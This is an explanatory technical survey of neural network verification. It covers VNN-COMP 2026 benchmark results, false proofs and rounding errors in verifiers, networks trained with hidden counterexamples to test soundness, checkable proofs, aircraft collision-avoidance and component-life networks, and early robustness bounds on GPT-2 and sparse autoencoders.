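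SAT ReLU offers a cleaner comparison because its creator, Edoardo Manino, fixed the correct answers in advance. He generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a satisfying assignment and 50 without, and turned each into a network similar to those in the NP-completeness proof. Eight tools found a counterexample for all 50 violated properties. Of those eight, four also proved all 50 true properties, PyRAT proved 39, ACT one, and NNV and its successor n2v none. The four tools' success is consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size, because these formulas have at most 100 variables.

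The table compares the winner and the baseline on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What its networks do | Instances | α,β-CROWN proofs | α,β-CROWN counterexamples | SuperSimple proofs | SuperSimple counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp | classify sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 161 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | classify small photographs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | classify slightly larger photographs | 200 | 139 | 38 | 0 | 35 |
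| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft on turns | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 | 38 |
| MalBeWare | classify malware | 150 | 121 | 29 | 120 | 29 |
| SAT ReLU | encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 | 50 | 50 | 31 | 34 |
| ml4acopf | plan power generation | 69 | 62 | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | classify photographs | 60 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found the same 33 counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. α,β-CROWN found each counterexample in 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, and SuperSimple found each in less than 2.5 seconds. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took 19 seconds or more.

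The zero partly reflects how the α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark. To make it challenging, they removed the images that plain CROWN, the first bounding method SuperSimple tries, can prove robust. They also kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18 per cent of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report "holds". The result therefore shows that the remaining properties need more than a quick bound, although a quick bound was enough for the images that were removed.

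On MalBeWare, by contrast, SuperSimple missed only one of the winner's 150 answers. Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks like this one that have become so easy that they no longer separate good tools from simple ones.

### Counterexamples that are hard to find

On the 15 benchmarks other than safenlp where SuperSimple has results, it found 80 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, two artificial benchmarks designed to test whether verifiers give correct answers, account for 61 of that difference. Another six come from ml4acopf, whose proposers chose the properties so that a simple run of projected gradient descent would find no violation. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six counterexamples there, and SuperSimple found none.

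The traffic sign benchmark is hard for a different reason, which is that its three networks are binarised. They round weights or activations to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, so the gradient gives an attack little help, as in the earlier example of a network that rounds its inputs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for only one, and no tool proved a property.

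Those 45 instances come from nine images, each tested with five values of ε from 1 to 15. A counterexample for one ε is also a counterexample for the same image at every larger ε, so the 36 successes represent far fewer separate discoveries.

Results can also depend on the details of the attack. On three instances from Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, took 17, 39 and 56 seconds to find a counterexample, while SuperSimple took less than 3 seconds on each. Perhaps α,β-CROWN's opening attack missed these counterexamples and a later stage found them. On another instance in the same benchmark, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4 seconds and α,β-CROWN found none.

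### What stayed undecided

α,β-CROWN left 208 instances undecided and gave one wrong answer. Of the undecided ones, 77 concern small vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images. Another 40 come from CIFAR-100, 28 from a benchmark with a limit of about 30 seconds per instance, 23 from TinyImageNet and 22 from Challenging Certified Training. Nearly all the rest concern traffic signs or a network that locates objects in images.

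Most of the 40 undecided CIFAR-100 properties are probably true. The time limit was 100 seconds, but α,β-CROWN found each of its 33 counterexamples in less than 1.3 seconds. If the opening attack had missed many violations, splitting would probably have found some of them later in the run, and it found none. This is only indirect evidence, because 100 seconds of splitting might still miss a counterexample that is hard to find.

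For the vision transformers, ACT returned "holds" on all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organisers accepted every answer because no tool produced a counterexample. The proposers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so few obvious violations remained that could have exposed a mistake.

Challenging Certified Training shows how many properties can stay undecided even when a network is trained to be verifiable. Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more of its answers robust. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5 per cent, and those timeouts took more than 830 hours of computing.

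The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3 per cent on one network to 14.3 per cent on another. The network with the most timeouts is the wider of two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. The table gives the results for both.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
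| Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one may be more robust. If every timed-out property held, certified accuracy would be 72.6 per cent for the narrower network and 74.6 per cent for the wider one.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 10 properties per network. Two had taken α,β-CROWN less than 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, and three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, while the other three had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. All of SuperSimple's 11 answers were counterexamples.

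### Changes since 2024

The number of settled instances is a poor measure of progress from one year to the next, because the regular track keeps growing. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 2,285 instances in 2024, when the regular track had 12 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the track had 16 in 2025. α,β-CROWN came first in both years.

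Several benchmarks appeared in both 2024 and 2026 with the same number of instances, and the table shows how many of those instances two tools settled.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN 2024 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | PyRAT 2024 | PyRAT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 186 |
| safenlp | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 863 | 1,047 |
| NN4Sys (networks inside computer systems) | 194 | 194 | 194 | 53 | 163 |
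| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 149 | 160 | 92 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 174 | 177 | 79 | 110 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 84 | 123 | no result | 70 |

α,β-CROWN had already settled everything on the first four benchmarks in 2024, so they can no longer measure its progress. It made its largest gain on the vision transformers and gained much less on the two photograph benchmarks. PyRAT improved on every benchmark in the table. It also moved from a machine without a graphics card to one with a card, so better hardware may explain part of its gain.

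A benchmark's instances can change between years even when its networks stay the same. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, several tools settled all 62 instances in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 30 of the properties held and 32 were violated, while in 2026, 45 held and 17 were violated, so the properties must have changed. Proposers can draw new properties at random each year, so small differences between years, such as the three extra answers on TinyImageNet, may come from easier images rather than a better tool.

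ACAS Xu does not have this problem because its properties are fixed, and its results have changed the most over the longer term. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of these networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 45 traffic sign instances in 2024, but for only 36 in 2026. The organisers checked counterexamples more strictly in 2026, which may explain the difference. If both years used the same images, the nine instances it left undecided in 2026 are probably violated too.

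Rankings are even harder to compare across years. NeuralSAT scored zero in the 2024 regular track because it wrote its answers in a format the scoring program was not designed to handle. When Brix and colleagues corrected for this, NeuralSAT moved from last place to second.

### What the competition cannot show

The regular track's benchmarks are not a representative sample of the networks people use. Researchers, many of whom also enter tools, propose the benchmarks, and the entrants vote on which to include. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the track's 24 benchmarks, one with outside collaborators.

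The seven benchmarks proposed by α,β-CROWN's team did not decide who won. α,β-CROWN earned the full 100 points on all 17 other benchmarks but fell short on three of its team's seven, and Vibecheck scored slightly higher on those seven. The choice of benchmarks matters more for the tools ranked below these two. PyRAT averaged 54 points on the seven and 84 on the rest, and NeuralSAT averaged 50 and 81. The seven may simply be harder, but a track with fewer of them would have shown a smaller gap between the two leaders and the other tools.

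Proposers also select instances by difficulty, so the share a tool settles does not predict how it will do on a new network. In Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN left 37 per cent of the selected instances undecided. It timed out on 5 per cent of all the test images for the same six networks, but it had more time for each image. Neither figure applies to a network trained in a different way.

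Tuning also makes the results harder to generalise. Developers can see the benchmarks before they submit their tools and choose different settings for each benchmark, as NNV's team does. The scores therefore reflect both the methods and each team's work configuring them. An engineer with a new network has no settings prepared by experts, so a tool's competition result is closer to what its developers can achieve than to what the engineer should expect on a first attempt.

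Brix and colleagues proposed that future competitions involve less tuning and include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still list both as ideas for the future. Until the organisers adopt them, prospective users would get a fairer test by running two or three of the leading tools with default settings on a random sample of the properties they care about.

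## Wrong answers from verifiers and how they are caught

Anyone who has the network can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that answers only "holds" gives the user nothing to check. The user has to trust both the method and the program that implements it, and a false "holds" may go unnoticed until somebody finds a counterexample.

### Bugs and rounding errors

A small oversight in a verifier's code can make it "prove" false statements. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) traced a series of false proofs to the way this library handled average pooling, a layer that slides a window over an image and replaces the numbers inside the window with their mean. The library's code was written for windows that move by their own width. When a network's window moved by a different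 amount, the library computed invalid bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

Rounding can produce a false "holds" even when the verifier has no bugs. Most proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps a limited number of digits. Suppose a verifier rounds every result to one decimal place. If its upper bound on y comes to 2.04, it stores 2.0 and reports that "y ≤ 2" holds, although it proved only "y ≤ 2.04". A careful verifier rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so it would store 2.1 and leave the property undecided. PyRAT's developers say their tool stays sound under rounding on an ordinary processor. They do not claim this for graphics cards, which PyRAT also uses for large networks.

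The network also rounds when it runs. In the two-neuron network, if x1 is at most 0.98, then y is at most 1.98 in exact arithmetic. A machine that rounds every sum to one decimal place turns both sums at the input (0.98, 0) into 1.0, so it outputs y = 2, which exceeds the limit even though the proof is correct. The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so its errors are much smaller, but they can matter when an output is very close to a limit.

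### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check, because the verifier and the organisers may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain why this was a mistake. For the two-neuron network, the property "y ≤ 2" is true when x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1. But if the input limits have a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool can submit (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002. The tolerance enlarges the square of allowed inputs, and the property is false on the larger square. The organisers could have accepted both one tool's proof of the original property and another tool's counterexample from the larger square.

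In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input limits exactly. The organisers ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output broke the condition with no tolerance applied, the counterexample counted as correct and refuted any answer of "holds". If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking the condition, the tool still earned its points, but the result could not refute another tool's proof.

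For the true property "y ≤ 2.00005", the input (1, 1) gives y = 2, which is 0.00005 below the limit. A tool that submits this input as a violation still earns points, although the property holds, and so does a tool that proves the property. The borderline input no longer counts against the proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference environment also rounds numbers, so an input very close to a limit might get a different verdict from another version of the same software.

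The organisers recorded 1,135 wrong results in the regular track. This total includes both false "holds" verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not show how often a tool proved something false. Agate produced 955 of the wrong results, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote. The organisers caught the bad counterexamples by running the network on each one.

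A false "holds" is harder to catch because the organisers can detect one only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. The true number of false proofs may therefore be higher than the recorded number.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to violate properties at inputs known only to the researchers. A verifier that returns "holds" for such a property must be wrong, whatever the other tools report.

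The main difficulty was hiding the planted counterexamples, because if a verifier's opening attack finds one, the proof method never runs and isn't tested. The researchers generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of them, created a nearby second input to serve as the counterexample. They did this by moving every number in the original input up or down at random by 98 to 100 per cent of the allowed distance ε. This puts the counterexample near a corner of the region, which has 2^75 corners when the input has 75 numbers.

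Training then pursued two goals at once. The first was to make the network give the planted input a wrong label, using the penalty

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right and s_wrong are the scores of the right label and the planted wrong one. The penalty reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to widen the lead and make the counterexample easier to find. The second goal was to resist attacks everywhere else. At each step the program attacked the network and trained it to give the right label on the inputs that the attack had produced. It kept the attack's results from the last 300 rounds, because training on new ones alone tended to undo earlier progress.

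Both the 0.01 limit and the use of older attack results mattered. On four test networks, training with the limit produced an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten, compared with at most 1.2 without it. Training on only the newest attack results produced no hidden counterexamples.

The finished collection had 26 small networks with ten planted counterexamples each. The researchers ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and a separate attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, which was much stronger than the one used in training. They kept the 206 counterexamples that survived both. On two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest input with the right label, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

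Three verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN returned "holds" for ten of the violated properties when it split on neurons and for seven when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT returned it for ten when splitting on neurons and four when splitting on inputs. The false proofs from these two verifiers all involved average pooling and led to the discovery of the bug in auto_LiRPA. The 2023 version of Marabou returned "holds" for 29 violated properties, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, an outside solver, but nobody has found the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could run on the vision transformers.

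A clean result on this test is weak evidence of soundness. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see whether the test would detect it. When they made the tools skip some of the new cases that splitting creates, the first false "holds" appeared only when the tools skipped between 38 and 45 per cent of them. When they shrank the bounds instead, the first false "holds" appeared at 26 to 50 per cent. A verifier that silently dropped a third of its cases would have passed, probably because the remaining cases were still too hard to settle within the 100-second limit.

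The 2026 competition included a new version of the benchmark, with 60 properties of two larger networks.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped its own tool, but Vibecheck found most of the counterexamples too. These successes make the benchmark less useful as a test of soundness, because a tool that finds a counterexample cannot give a false proof for that property. CORA found none of them, so its proof method was tested on every violated property, and it still produced no recorded false "holds". Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against any new attack that finds the hidden counterexamples.

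### Testing verifiers against each other and against the network

Differential testing compares the answers of several programs and works on any network they all support, whereas hidden counterexamples require specially trained networks. *DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) applies it to the verifiers Marabou, ERAN and Neurify. The program starts with one digit classifier and one local robustness property and randomly changes either. It may add noise to the weights, swap two neurons, or raise the property's ε from 0.1 to 0.15. It gives the altered problem to all three verifiers and reports a possible bug if one of them disagrees with the others or crashes.

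A round of testing took an average of 39.6 seconds on an ordinary computer. The method found two possible bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. By publication, developers had confirmed the two in ERAN and fixed one of them. Xie and Zhang do not say how many of the five were false proofs and how many were crashes or other disagreements.

Verifiers that share a component can share its mistakes. On one of the average pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both answered "holds" for all nine violated properties when they split on neurons. Comparing only these two tools' answers would not have revealed the errors.

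Another check runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values inside it stay within the bounds that the verifier computed. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT includes this check, and they cite a 2026 paper on the method by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui; Sui is on the ACT team. If a faulty verifier put the first ReLU of the two-neuron network between 0 and 1.5, a single run on (1, 1) would expose the error, because that ReLU returns 2 there. The check can reveal a bad bound in an early layer even when the property has no counterexample. It misses a bad bound if no sample produces a value outside it.

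### "Holds" verdicts based on sampling

SobolBox's "holds" verdicts are usually true, but they are not proofs. The tool spreads sample inputs evenly over the region, refines the most promising ones by optimisation, and treats the lowest and highest outputs it has found as the network's full range. It answers "holds" if nothing in that range would violate the property. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". If its search on the two-neuron network found no output above 1.9, SobolBox would accept the false property "y ≤ 1.99".

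In the regular track, the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 "holds" verdicts and recorded only two wrong results. Of these verdicts, 194 came from three benchmarks whose networks have two to five inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all of those properties. With so few inputs, a search can cover the input region well. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found fewer than a third of the counterexamples and never answered "holds".

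This record shows that SobolBox's guesses are usually right on small regions. Relying on them would be risky where a violation could be rare or deliberately hidden. SoundnessBench would have tested such cases, but SobolBox was not entered in it.

The case also shows that the competition's organisers can do little to tell a proof from a good guess, because both look the same to them. They learned from Das that SobolBox's verdicts are unsound.

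### ACT's answers on the vision transformers

On the vision transformers, ACT answered "holds" 200 times and α,β-CROWN 123 times. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT's answers still stand. ACT may have proved all 200 properties, or it may have a bug that affects this kind of network.

Zhou and colleagues describe a similar case from 2023, when Marabou reported verifying every property in a vision transformer benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team and no entrant could produce a counterexample. Investigators later found these results unsound and traced the problem to Marabou's use of an outside solver. The same version of Marabou went on to answer "holds" for 19 of the 20 violated vision transformer properties in SoundnessBench.

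ACT's other results give some further reason for caution. Its lead on the transformers is surprising because on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with more conventional image classifiers, it proved 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers also recorded ten wrong results for ACT on other benchmarks. Three were on collision-avoidance properties that other tools proved, so ACT must have reported violations that it could not support. The other seven were on violated properties, and the published counts do not show whether ACT answered "holds" or returned an invalid counterexample.

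None of this shows that any of the 200 answers is false. Most of the properties could well be true, because the α,β-CROWN team had filtered out images that a strong attack could break. The team itself warns that this filtering also makes the benchmark a poor test of soundness. The question remains open until someone finds a single valid counterexample, which would show that ACT was wrong, or independently proves the properties that only ACT has claimed.

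### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make a "holds" answer checkable by writing out its proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes such a proof as a tree of cases. Each branch point splits a case into smaller ones, and each case at the end of a branch comes with numbers that prove it contains no counterexample.

In one case of the proof that y ≤ 2.5 for the two-neuron network, both ReLUs are on, so y = 2·x1. A counterexample would need y > 2.5. The proof for this case is the number 2, a multiplier for the limit x1 ≤ 1. The checker multiplies, gets 2·x1 ≤ 2, and concludes that y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take a solver a long time, but checking them takes only multiplication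 and addition. The checker also has to confirm that the cases together cover the whole region.

Isac and colleagues point out that checking needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding. If rounding has made the verifier wrongly report that a property holds, the multipliers for some case will fail to produce a contradiction, and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback is the size of the proofs. Reluplex's proofs for the collision-avoidance networks took about 37,000 splits each, and a written version would need a similar number of cases. It would also have to justify the bounds it uses. The line h ≤ z/2 + 1, for example, is valid only because z lies between −2 and 2, so the proof must establish that first. Verifiers store many such intermediate results in case they become useful, and the finished proof often doesn't need them.

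*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ways to find and delete unnecessary lemmas in proofs. The best of them shortened proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. These methods cannot help when a proof has too many necessary cases.

A checker can also have bugs, although it is much simpler than a verifier and so there is less to get wrong. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the checker built into Marabou uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that calculates exactly. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that the checker can be proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker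 for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) reports guarantees of the checker's correctness, including a proof of the Farkas lemma. Greater reliability usually makes a checker slower on large proofs, so the 2023 version offers several modes with different tradeoffs between speed and reliability.

Researchers built these checkers for Marabou, which did not enter the 2026 competition. The tools that did enter could submit a "holds" verdict without a proof. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal and cite two newer methods for producing them, one based on abstraction by Elboher and colleagues (2025) and one by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026). Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT. A compulsory proof would have settled the question about ACT, because a checker would have accepted or rejected each of its 200 answers separately.

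A proof normally covers the network in exact arithmetic, so even an exact checker confirms the result only for that arithmetic. On the machine that rounds every sum to one decimal place, each of the two sums can be off by 0.05, so y can be off by 0.1. An engineer who needs y to stay at or below 2.5 on that machine should ask the verifier to prove "y ≤ 2.4".

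## Verification and testing in aircraft systems and on large models

Two of the problem sets in the verification competition come from systems proposed for real aircraft, one for avoiding collisions and the other for predicting how long aircraft parts will last. Engineers could write some of their requirements for both systems as properties. This is much harder to do for a language model, and the proofs that researchers have managed for language models cover far less.

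### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Katz and colleagues describe a prototype that replaces the table with 45 networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed, and the other four are weak or strong turns to the left or right.

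Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that these simulations could not rule out faults in networks with continuous inputs, and used their program Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property | What it requires | Networks checked | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
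| 2 | similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 9 and 10 | consistent advice in one input region | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
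| 8 | large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 36 violations, 35 did not lead to any repair. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour proved acceptable on review, so property 2 was stricter than the engineers needed.

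The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault, because the network's advice differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Verification also proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in the regions that properties 3 and 4 describe, which simulations could not have done.

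Those proofs do not extend to the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of the 45 networks violate property 3. Both must be among those three unless one of the results is wrong. Whether the two networks' advice is dangerous depends on how soon the aircraft will lose vertical separation, and each network assumes a fixed time for this. Property 7, which Reluplex left undecided, also turned out to be false; Das and Mohalik later listed it as violated.

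Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five inputs of one network. For one input, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input number could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

### Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on how proofs might support the approval of a neural network. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, examines formal methods (mathematical proof techniques used in engineering) as part of "learning assurance", EASA's term for showing that a developer has trained and checked a network properly.

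The industrial example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a component such as a bearing. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to decide when to replace the part, and a later version might inform pilots in flight. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the benchmark Collins built from this work, which includes three convolutional networks of different sizes and three kinds of property.

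The first kind is robustness, which limits how much the estimate may change when some inputs change slightly. The second is monotonicity, which requires that the predicted life not go up when a sign of wear increases and everything else stays the same. The third requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. Verifiers now handle all three well, and several tools settled every case in the benchmark in 2026.

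None of these properties requires the estimate to be accurate. A network that always predicted 500 hours would be perfectly robust and would never predict a longer life for a more worn part. Engineers can learn whether real bearings last as long as the network predicts only by testing its predictions against records of bearings that wore out.

Aviation authorities have been working out how to combine such evidence. EASA's concept papers on AI set objectives for approving machine learning, but according to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, further research was needed to find practical ways of meeting some of them. The MLEAP research project was set up to recommend methods and tools. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and the visual inspection of aircraft as the project's three trial applications. According to the same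 document, the Collins study identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. In the United States, NASA (2024) compiled the kinds of evidence needed to assure machine-learned components in aircraft.

Where a proof would fit in such a file is clearer than how much testing it could replace. A proof of monotonicity removes the need to test for monotonicity in the region it covers, at least if the proof also accounts for rounding, but measuring accuracy still requires just as many worn-out bearings.

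### Proving that a system stays safe over time

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the network's output changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the next input.

A verifier can check a closed-loop system by computing every state the system could be in after one step, then every state it could reach from those, and so on. If none of these states is a collision, the system is safe for the steps computed. Each step starts from the previous step's approximation, so errors accumulate.

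Suppose the two-neuron network from the earlier sections controls a cart that starts at a position x between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are x1 = x and x2 = 0, and at each step the cart moves back by y/4. For positive x the network returns y = 2x, so each step halves the cart's position and the cart never goes below 0. Interval arithmetic ignores how y depends on x, so the range it computes grows even though the true range shrinks. It puts the cart between −0.5 and 1 after one step, −1 and 1 after two, and −1.5 and 1 after three. After the third step, the verifier can no longer prove that the cart stays above −1.2.

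*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes closed-loop safety proofs for two open-source systems based on early designs from the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS advises on climbing and descending, and HorizontalCAS advises on turning. These proofs are closer to what a regulator wants than any of the ten properties, but they also depend on a model of how the aircraft respond to the advice. If a real aircraft turns more slowly than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply to it.

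Tools for this kind of problem are compared every year. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools applied to 12 benchmarks. One tool, immrax, gave different results from the others on two benchmarks, a pendulum and a system that controls a vehicle's orientation. The report attributes this to a difference in how immrax represented the problem. Two correct tools can therefore disagree if they prove statements about slightly different systems.

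### The largest transformers with proved properties

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Parts of the network called attention heads then compute how much each token should draw on the others. Finally, the model scores every token that could come next.

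The natural property to verify is a form of local robustness, in which the highest-scoring next token stays the same when each number in the embeddings changes by at most ε. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked this property for 50 inputs to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using ε = 0.002. Their program certified for 45 inputs that none of the other 19 leading candidates could overtake the top token. It certified for 20 inputs that no other token in the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 could do so.

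These results are not quite proofs. The program replaces the model's layers with a linear approximation and adds a margin for the error. It estimates that error from samples and doubles the estimate, but the result can still be too low. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound and point out that attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is reassuring, but it is evidence from testing rather than proof. Their method also has a fully proved version of the margin, which is looser.

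The region is also very small. The researchers calculate that an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so the guarantee covers no rewording that a user could type.

The program needs no sampled estimate for the first layer of GPT-2, where Zhang and colleagues proved in 70 per cent of cases that an attention head keeps drawing most on the same token when ε is 0.001. Attacks failed to change that token in 73 per cent of cases, so the proofs missed few cases where the property holds. An earlier study had concluded that two of these heads do the same job, spotting repeated names. With ε at 0.0005, the proof succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other.

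Researchers have also proved properties of individual parts of larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders, small networks attached to a language model to translate its internal numbers into a short list of labelled features. An auditor who reads those features relies on the translation being accurate. The property to be proved is that, for every internal state in a given set, each number in the autoencoder's reconstruction is within δ of the original.

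For GPT-2 they could prove this at every layer, but δ grew in later layers, "arguably to a degree that does not allow for meaningful interpretations anymore". Attacks also found large errors in those layers, so loose bounds are not the only reason for the large values. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved δ by about 90 per cent at one layer, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. The same kind of proof worked on components attached to Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

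Ladner and Althoff do not claim to have verified a whole model. They build the set of internal states at each layer from sampled inputs, so the set may leave out states that a reworded input would produce. They propose linking the layers by proving that every output of one block lies inside the set assumed for the next. So far the sets are too small for this, by a factor of five at the sixth layer of GPT-2.

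### Why proofs do not yet reach whole language models

Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all the properties it was given for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left many undecided for vision transformers, one of which has only about 75,000 parameters.

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their product between −1 and 1. If q and k are always equal, the product is a square and can't be negative, but interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −1. Splitting helps less than it does with ReLUs, because a product of two varying numbers isn't linear even over a very small range. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*,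 propose linear bounds on these products with adjustable settings, similar to α-CROWN's adjustable slopes for ReLUs.

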